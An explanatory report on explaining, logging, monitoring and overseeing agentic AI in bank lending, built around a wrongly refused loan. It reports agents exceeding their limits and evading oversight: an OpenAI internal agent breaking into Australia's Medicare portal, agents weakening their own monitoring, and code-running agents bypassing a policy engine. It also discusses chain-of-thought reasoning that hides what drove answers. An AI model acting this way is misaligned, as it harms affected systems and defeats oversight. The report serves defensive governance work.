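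Some explanations would reveal other people's data or a supplier's trade secrets. For example, the system may have compared the taxi driver with past borrowers, whose files are also personal data. According to the CJEU, the company must give such information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A national law that excludes access to trade secrets as a general rule conflicts with the GDPR. This procedure doesn't help a bank whose supplier never gave it the information, so the bank has to secure access in its contract with the supplier.

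These rules may change, because a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, not yet adopted, would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council was about to start negotiating the final text. Articles 15 and 22 apply in their present form until those negotiations produce a law.

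Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

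If an officer really reviewed the taxi driver's file, her case might fall outside Article 22, but she could still use Article 86. The bank would have to tell her that the system, and not the officer, had reduced her income. But the rules that make a lending system high-risk apply only from December 2027, so probably no one can rely on Article 86 against a bank before then.

### Specific reasons under US credit law

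In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

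The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. American law therefore requires less than the CJEU does. A US bank could name the taxi driver's occupation as a reason without telling her that an accepted income of €2,400 would have been enough.

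The commentary also requires lenders that combine a scorecard with human judgement to take their reasons from the component that the applicant failed. These must be factors from the scorecard if it rejected her, or from the loan officer's assessment if she passed the scorecard but the officer turned her down. The rule is much older than AI agents, but it suits them well because the bank has to explain the part of the system that determined the outcome. It works less well when one component's result merely follows from another's mistake. The taxi driver failed the 40% rule because the model had lowered her income figure. Since the reasons must be accurate, a letter that mentions only her debts would be risky.

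The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these rules apply to algorithms. Under the circulars, a lender that uses a complex model must still give specific reasons, and it cannot pick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason is inaccurate. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should check the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

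### What a trace explains

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation generally assumes a firm can explain why its controls failed. For an agent system, the bank would start with the trace, which would show that the system retrieved the lending policy, queried the bureau and loaded the note about taxi drivers, and that the model then recorded an income of €2,210.

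The trace shows that the lower figure came after the note, but not that the note caused it. People who read the trace will suspect the note because it offers a convincing explanation, and they will often be right, even though the trace would look the same if the model had misread a payslip and arrived at €2,210 that way.

The engineer can test the suspicion by running the application again without the note. If the model reduces the income in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in one of 20 without it, that is good evidence that the note mattered. As with the test for drift, this takes a saved copy of the memory and several runs of each kind.

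This method becomes less reliable when a run contains more than one fault. Suppose the document search had also returned an expired policy with a limit of 35%. If the engineer removes the note, the taxi driver's payments come to 37% of her income, and the system still refuses the loan. If the engineer puts the note back and restores the current policy, the payments come to 43% of the reduced income, above the 40% limit, and the system still refuses. It approves the loan only when the engineer corrects both faults. An engineer who tested the faults only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the refusal.

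### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the developer makes this text available, the bank can store it in the trace. The text seems to provide the missing explanation, since it describes in ordinary language why the model took each step.

Researchers have tested whether such text reflects what drove the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic did a similar experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They put hints in the questions, and in most cases where a hint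 changed the answer, the written reasoning didn't mention it.

A bank can run its own version of this test. It could take 50 applications from taxi drivers, change the occupation to bus driver and leave everything else alone. If the accepted income changes, occupation affected the result. The bank can then check how often the written reasoning in those cases cites occupation as a factor.

Reasoning can also be readable but still a poor explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Its scores do not cover faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. Reed and colleagues write that a model's explanation of itself "has no necessary connection with the truth".

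Even so, the text is useful for catching problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Partial or occasionally misleading text can still give a monitor useful clues, but a refusal letter has to give the real reason. If the reasoning mentions the taxi-driver note, the engineer knows what to test, but she can't conclude that the note had no effect just because the reasoning leaves it out.

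The evidence for explaining a model's behaviour may also be getting scarcer. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), counts working out what happened after an incident as part of oversight, and a bank does much the same when it investigates a wrong refusal.

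In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two possible reasons, which were how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and some changes in model design improved the ability to reason without writing. Later stages of training could increase control over the text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that this could happen, partly because training a model to give answers people like can also influence the reasoning that leads to them.

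Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately altered to make their reasoning less informative, and monitoring improved for all three. It also helped with models that had not been altered this way. But the bank cannot apply this training to a model that it rents.

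Developers can at least report whether the reasoning is still usable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes an indicator for each. Until suppliers publish such indicators, a bank that upgrades its model should repeat its own test with changed occupations. It shouldn't rely on reasoning text for its refusal letters, because the next version may no longer produce it.

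### Finding the step that failed

Engineers with hundreds of runs to investigate would like software to read the traces and identify the faulty step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether software can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their dataset, Who&When, contains annotated records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, people identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

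The researchers had language models read the records in different ways, such as all at once or one step at a time. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing.

Later methods did better by working out what would have happened if a step had been different. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., September 2025) had a model infer the hidden cause of an action, imagine a correction and predict the result. This method found the right step in 47% of the runs from automatically designed systems in Who&When, and in 29% of the longer runs from hand-built systems. *AgenTracer*, from the same month, replayed runs with corrections and planted faults in successful ones to produce thousands of examples with known causes. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger general-purpose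 models by up to 18 percentage points.

All of these results are more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher. The measure is also strict, since a method gets no credit for pointing to the step just before the right one, even though an engineer would soon find the fault from there. But even perfect accuracy on Who&When would not show that a method can detect failures, because every record in the dataset is a known failure, and a bank may not know which of its refusals were wrong. The definition of a decisive step also assumes that correcting one step would have made the run succeed. In the case with both the note and the expired policy, no single correction is enough, so the run has no decisive step.

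The AgenTracer approach is still worth copying. The bank's testers could plant known faults, such as an expired policy or a false note, in copies of old applications and measure how often the bank's tools and staff find them. This would give the bank an accuracy figure for its own system and let it tell an examiner how much confidence to place in an investigation.

### Do more components make decisions harder to explain?

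There is a fairly strong case that agent systems are harder to explain. Every component that adds text to the model's input is another possible cause of its output, and one cause can hide another. Many components also come from outside suppliers. Reed and colleagues argue that knowledge of risks is scattered among the companies that build, adapt and use a system, often because of commercial confidentiality, so none of them has a complete picture. Some risks arise only when the technologies interact, and no supplier may know about those. Nannini and colleagues list transparency across chains of several parties among the problems specific to agents.

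However, a system made of parts can be easier to explain than a single large model. Suppose the bank gave one model the whole file and asked it to approve or refuse. The bank could only estimate what income would have been enough, by changing the figure and rerunning the application many times. If the bank instead applies the 40% rule with a few lines of ordinary code, anyone can divide €960 by 0.4 and see that an income of €2,400 would have been enough to meet the rule. That answer is exact and the same on every run. With a simple scorecard, the bank can likewise list exactly how many points an applicant lost on each factor.

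In a related argument in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She also disputed, especially for structured data such as income and payment history, the assumption that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Agent systems make her advice easier to follow with messy documents, because a language model can read payslips and leave the decision to a scorecard.

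The reply works only if the rule makes the decision. In the taxi driver's case, the code applied the 40% limit correctly, but the model had already determined the outcome by reducing her income figure. A letter based on the code's calculation would have been precise but misleading. Correct arithmetic can make this harder to notice, because it gives an officer less reason to question the number that went into it.

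The bank can check how much its rule explains by taking 200 past refusals, having staff copy the incomes and debts straight from the documents, and applying the rule again. If 188 results stay the same, the rule is the real reason for those refusals. The other 12 resulted from how the system handled the figures, and the bank has to investigate them and probably correct some decisions. The more often the results differ, the less the rule explains, however clear the code is.

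By this standard, memory makes the lending system's decisions harder to explain, as the taxi driver's refusal shows. Retrieval adds less difficulty if the trace records which version of the policy the model received. The rule helps as long as the model may only copy figures from documents and must mark any that it changed. The effect of a checking agent is less clear, because its written objections look like reasons but come from another language model and may be no more faithful than the reasons the first model gives.

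Some cases don't fit a rule, such as that of an applicant whose income fell because she was ill. A bank that ignored her circumstances to keep its explanations simple would serve her badly. The officer who takes over her file can give the reasons for the decision.

Officers' explanations can also be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong explanations of their own choices. An officer who distrusts taxi drivers may sincerely write that the income looked uncertain. The bank cannot remove the officer's prejudice and repeat the decision, but with an agent system it can delete the note and rerun the application.

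The resulting design is fairly simple. The model extracts figures and links each one to a page in the applicant's documents. Fixed rules make the decision wherever the policy allows, and the reasons in the letter come from the rule's record, not from a model. For the taxi driver, software would catch the mismatch between the €2,210 and the €2,600 on her payslips and stop the application before any letter went out.

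## What must be recorded and monitored once the system is running?

The bank could trace its refusal of the taxi driver's application to a stored note only because it had recorded the run and kept a copy of the system's memory. EU law will require some of those records for high-risk systems. The bank also has to notice faults in a live system before they affect many applicants. This is harder because nobody can read everything that hundreds of runs produce.

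### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and they must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, so a bank has to choose which fields to log for its other high-risk systems.

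Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for lending, since a borrower may dispute a decision much later. US lenders must generally keep a consumer's application and related records for 25 months after telling them the decision.

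Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The lending bank is both provider and deployer and can see its own data. A vendor sees little of how its system performs for customers, so it has to arrange access to that data in its contracts.

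Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These are faults that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, and in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, the Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

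One wrongly refused loan is probably not a serious incident, but unlawful discrimination against an ethnic group resulting from the note about taxi drivers could be one. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. The bank's engineers should therefore suspend the memory and save a copy instead of deleting the note at once.

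Other laws have shorter deadlines. If a letter reveals another customer's debts, the GDPR gives the bank 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under DORA, a bank must send a first notice of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Both laws already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties.

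### What a useful trace contains

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing AI in large organisations, describes a customer-support agent that finds a policy, recommends an action, opens a case and drafts a reply. The agent might use a superseded policy or another team's stored note, or call a tool with wider permissions than the employee has. Even if the agent's model follows its instructions perfectly, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened from the logs.

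For document retrieval, Sure's minimum record includes the query, the identity of the user or agent, whether they were judged entitled to the material, the sources and their versions, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting those sources. The bank can keep a similar record for every component.

| Component | Version | Input | Output | Permission used | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
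| Model and planner | Model, instructions, settings | Full text received | Text or proposed action | Tools on offer | Who released this version | Action carried out or refused |
| Orchestrator | Software release | Plan and earlier results | Next call | Components it may start | Who approved the plan, if anyone | Step completed, failed or skipped |
| Retrieval | Search index and documents | Query | Passages found | Whose access rights applied | Who released each document | Passages that reached the model |
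| Bureau lookup | Connector | Identity details sent | Credit report | Key used | Who authorised the search | Mark left on the applicant's file |
| Memory | Snapshot | Note proposed or requested | Note stored or loaded | Right to read or write | Who accepted a new note | Later runs that used it |
| Checking agent | Model and instructions | Draft and evidence | Approval or objection | Files it could open | Who overrode it, if anyone | Draft sent on or returned |
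| Guardrail | Rule | Proposed action | Pass or block | Actions it may stop | Approval record it checked | Whether the action stopped |
| Letter tool | Software and template | Address, outcome, text | "Sent" or an error | Key used | Officer and time | Whether the letter left the bank |

The trace needs separate fields for a tool's output and the actual result, since a letter tool may return "sent" even though the mail server rejected the message. The trace should also include actions that a guardrail blocked, since an agent that tried 30 times to send an unapproved letter needs attention even if no letter went out.

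A typical system keeps most of these records, but in separate logs with different clocks and reference numbers. The bank can give each run a number and have every component copy that number into its log. If a supplier's tool can't do that, the bank can at least record each request as it leaves and each reply as it arrives. The bank needs a complete trace to investigate properly, although even that doesn't prove why the model reached its answer.

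### The conflict with data minimisation

The GDPR lets an organisation keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Recording a full trace makes these limits harder to meet. An agent's software includes earlier material in each new input, so a run with 40 model calls could store the same payslip 40 times. The log also gives somebody another place to steal the payslip from.

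Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, suggest dividing the audit trail into two tiers. The first is a permanent record of what the system did and which rules applied, and auditors have broad access to it. The second holds the content of each step and is more restricted. Staff open it only to investigate an incident. In the lending system, the first tier might show that version 12 of the letter tool sent a refusal at 14:05 with a named officer's approval. The second would hold the letter and payslips.

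The bank could save each document once and have the trace store a reference to it and a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. This removes the duplicates, but the GDPR still applies to both tiers. A record that the system refused application 5,012 is still personal data if the bank can link the number to a person, so the bank should not keep that tier permanently either.

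However, once the bank deletes the content, it can no longer rerun the application. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to keep content for as long as a complaint or claim is likely, delete it on a fixed date unless a dispute is open, and record why it chose that period.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Most controls check one action at a time, so they would miss the leak through three separately approved tools, because each step was allowed. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations firms care about arise from sequences of steps, or "paths".

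They propose a policy engine, software outside the agent that receives each proposed action before it runs. The engine applies a set of rules, each of which can be written as

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity and registered purpose, Pᵢ is the list of steps so far, s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate rule j. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Written instructions to a model don't count as rules here, because they make a bad action less likely but don't block it.

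Suppose the bank permits a decision letter only after the affordability check, in which software applies the 40% limit on debt payments. The rule gives 1 if the proposed action is a letter and the path contains no completed check for that application, and 0 otherwise. The letter tool has the same permissions in all three of these runs:

| Steps so far | Result for "send letter" |
|---|---|
| Read payslips, query bureau, check affordability, officer approves | 0: the letter goes out |
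| Read payslips, query bureau, officer approves | 1: the engine stops the letter |
| Check affordability, receive a new payslip, officer approves | 0, although the check is out of date |

The last run shows that the bank has to rewrite the rule to require a check completed after the latest change to the applicant's income or debts. When the rule gives 1, the engine can end the run, but Kaptein and colleagues also allow it to "steer", for example by pausing until the missing step is complete. The engine can apply the rule using a few stored facts, such as whether the check is complete and current, without rereading the whole path each time.

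The shared record matters when agents divide the work. In one of their examples, an adviser's agent that has seen confidential deal data delegates a task to a trading agent, and together they breach an information barrier that neither breaches alone. In the lending system, the drafter might open another customer's file and the checker might then send the letter. A rule applied only to the checker's path would not connect the two actions.

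Kaptein and colleagues designed each rule to give the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can recompute a past decision. But they report no experiments, and all three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Kyvvu's engine uses the scores as indications of severity, because nobody has yet compared them with real violation rates. This matters in practice because the engine combines scores with the formula 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ). Ten rules that each give 0.05 produce 0.40, which could block an action that no single rule would stop. The formula also assumes that the rules' errors are independent, so two rules that measure nearly the same thing count it twice.

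An agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass the engine by calling a tool directly. If the engine fails, the bank must either stop all its agents or let them continue without it. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. If an outside agent service supplies only logs, the bank can use the same rules to detect violations but not to prevent them. Slow drift may also go undetected if every step stays below the threshold.

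Several of these objections matter less for the letter rule, which gives only 0 or 1 and needs no calibration. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful rules to be like this, and recommend first running a new rule without enforcement to see what it would have blocked. In a fixed workflow, the code already guarantees the order, so the rule adds most when an agent chooses its own steps. But the rule confirms only that the check took place, so the taxi driver's application would pass because the software did check affordability, using an income of €2,210.

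### One real alarm in 368

Some faults, such as a misleading summary or a strange series of searches, cannot be detected with a definite rule. To detect them, a bank may use a monitor, often another language model, that checks each step and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. Because the monitor checks every step, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If these errors are independent, it flags about 33% of harmless 40-step runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Suppose also that one run in 1,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of those. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 33,070 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one flagged run in 368 is harmful.

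A bank with 500 applications a month would have to review almost 2,000 flagged files a year to find five or six bad ones. At ten minutes each, that would take about 330 hours, and reviewers who almost never find a fault are likely to stop looking carefully. If adding components lengthens the runs, the monitor would flag more of the harmless ones, reaching 45% at 60 steps.

The bank can change how it uses the alarms. In the second and third rows of the table, the numbers of bad runs found are assumptions for illustration.

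| Method, per 100,000 runs | Bad runs found | Harmless runs to review | Share of reviewed runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every run with an alarm | 90 | 33,070 | 1 in 368 |
| Review runs with at least two alarms | 70 | 6,070 | 1 in 88 |
| Rank all runs and review the top 1% | 60 | 940 | 1 in 17 |
| Cut false alarms to one in 4,000 steps | 90 | 990 | 1 in 12 |

Requiring two alarms helps less if false alarms occur together, as when one unreadable payslip sets off several. Ranking works only if bad runs tend to get higher scores, and here it leaves 40 bad runs unread instead of 10. Ranking suits a bank that can review a fixed number of files and wants to start with the most suspicious. Improving accuracy at each step helps more than either method, but is usually harder.

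Grouping alarms by cause saves work without discarding any alarms. If 120 of a month's 165 flagged files have the same payslip layout, staff can investigate the layout once and correct the monitor. They should still open several files from the group, because a real fault can set off the same alarm as a harmless cause.

None of these methods shows how many bad runs the monitor misses. In the first row, ten bad runs remain among the almost 67,000 that nobody reviews, and a random sample of 500 of those runs would include none of the ten about 93% of the time. The bank would learn more by running the monitor on the old applications in which its testers have planted known faults.

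### What British firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA and the fourth in a series, gives some idea of how many firms monitor their systems. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the regulators published the results on 26 October. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full survey, including its detailed questions about agents.

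| Answer | Share of firms completing the full survey |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Plan to deploy them within 12 months | 14% |
| Use agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Use agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
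| Carry out ongoing monitoring | Around half |

A firm can be counted at more than one of the four levels of autonomy because it can have several kinds of agent. Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents helped with office productivity and coding. Sixteen per cent of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. A bank whose system decided loan applications and sent the letters without human supervision would therefore be unusual.

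The gap between written policies and monitoring is the most worrying result. If 80% of these firms have agents and only half carry out ongoing monitoring, at least 30% have agents without it. Periodic system reviews and leakage testing were no more common than ongoing monitoring. Outside suppliers may make monitoring harder. They provided 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, and about a third of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint.

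The survey was voluntary and open until 31 July (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). It can show that the practices exist and roughly how common they are among the firms that answered, but not a reliable rate for the industry, because the FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms and those most interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. It also can't show how well firms monitor, since a firm that reads a monthly dashboard and one that checks every action could both answer yes.

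Comparisons over time also need care. The share of respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but according to DIGIT, the regulators cautioned that both the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a full assessment of the sector.

### The Medicare portal breach

In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and obtained public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The delays are unusually well documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, in Australian time:

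| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

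The prime minister gave the date of the breach as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), presumably because it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

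OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. The prime minister also said that nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI evidently had records of the run, since its staff found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But up to 54 days passed before the security team documented it, and according to the released timeline, Services Australia investigated only after it read the email. Across billions of runs, even a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million would produce thousands of false alarms. A rule about sequences of actions might have worked better, because a request to a public website looks ordinary by itself but is more suspicious when the same agent has just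 failed to get restricted data elsewhere. Some agents have also weakened their own monitoring, so a bank should keep its logs and alarms where its agents have no permission to change them.

OpenAI took another 29 days to notify the agency after documenting the breach. It would have missed the EU's 15-day limit, which did not apply to an internal research agent that entered an Australian server. That limit also starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days, and a firm that monitors badly gets a later deadline.

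OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. If the credit bureau discovered that the lending bank's agent was searching for the wrong people, its warning could be delayed in the same way. Each supplier needs a named contact at the bank who can suspend the agent at any hour, and the bank needs a named contact at each supplier. The bank can test the arrangement by sending an unannounced message at the same hour and timing the reply.

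## Where can a person usefully intervene?

The bank's staff can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch runs in progress or review decisions afterwards, and they usually suspend the agent only as a last resort. These checks take time, and people who approve a long series of requests can miss most of the dangerous ones. The bank therefore has to choose a few points where an officer has the information, time and power to change the outcome.

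### What Article 14 requires

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

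- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires people, normally two, to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which steps need approval.

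These abilities don't guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake. The officer who refused the taxi driver could have overridden the system, but never compared its income figure with her payslips.

### Approval before an action and supervision during it

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. Approval can prevent harm, but it delays every run, including the correct ones. Supervision lets the work continue, but it only helps if the supervisor notices a fault in time. If a system sends 1,000 letters over an eight-hour day and the supervisor takes 20 minutes to spot a faulty template, about 40 faulty letters will already have gone out. Holding every letter for an hour before sending it would give the supervisor time to stop them.

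*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints, which pause every run at the same step, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to hand over to a person. It describes a public body whose system sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the responsible department. The design included a checkpoint at which an expert confirmed each email. As the system became more accurate, the developers dropped the checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert.

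That was reasonable because a department that receives the wrong document can forward it. A refused applicant has no such easy remedy. Escalation also depends on the system detecting that a case is difficult, so a model that confidently discounts a taxi driver's income would not escalate the application.

### One hundred staff hours a day

Suppose a large lender processes 1,000 applications a day, and each needs three approvals that take two minutes each. The approvals would take 100 staff hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people. Adding two tools that each need an approval would raise the total to 167 hours. Cutting each approval to 30 seconds would leave an officer barely enough time to open and read a payslip.

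Even people with enough time may rely on the system too much. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Experience reduces this over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

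Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

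Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own code. A loan officer whose name is on the decision may be more careful than they were. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A bank could use such a classifier to show its officers fewer requests, but it would still need human reviewers to comply with Article 14.

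The type of question also seems to matter. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's individual permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about the direction of the work than about one command in a long series, although most individual commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a plan only because another approach seems better. An officer is likely to give more thought to "Should we refuse this applicant?" than to "May the system search the policy library?"

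Experienced users give coding agents more freedom than new users do, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The data don't show how many serious errors users missed.

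In a sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, nearly half of them for software engineering, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. In the lending system, sending one letter in a 20-step run would make 5% of the steps irreversible, still few enough for an officer to check each one carefully.

### Checkpoints in the lending system

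The bank can place its checkpoints according to how much harm a mistake at each step would do, whether staff can reverse it, and how often the step occurs. Suppose the bank handles 500 applications a month and refuses 150.

| Step | Harm if wrong | Can the bank reverse it? | Monthly volume | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a policy document | Wrong rule for many applicants | Yes, but it must reopen earlier decisions | 2 | Approve each document |
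| Store a memory note | Unfair treatment of many applicants | Yes, but it must reopen earlier decisions | 10 | Approve each note |
| Query the credit bureau | A search on the wrong person | Partly | 500 | Software matches identity details; an officer handles mismatches |
| Approve a loan within policy | Unaffordable debt, or a loss for the bank | Until it pays out | 350 | Check 35 at random before payment |
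| Refuse a loan | The applicant goes without the money | Not fully after the letter goes out | 150 | Review every file before the letter |

If each refusal takes 15 minutes and every other check takes ten, officers spend about 45 hours a month on this, plus time for any mismatched searches. Three two-minute approvals on every application would take 50 hours. The bank spends slightly less time but gives each refusal a proper review. The loans that no officer checks are automated decisions, so the bank needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for them.

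An officer's time is probably best spent checking the memory notes, because each one can affect many people. An officer who rejected the note about taxi drivers would have protected all 32 applicants whose income the system discounted.

For refusals, the officer could enter the income from the payslips before seeing the system's figure, and software could then compare the two. The bank can also ask the applicant to check the figure. Safin and Balta describe a tool that matches projects to public funding, which shows applicants the details it has extracted and lets them make corrections before the search begins. The taxi driver would have noticed the discount immediately. An applicant whose income the system had overstated has less reason to object, so the bank still needs the comparison with the payslips.

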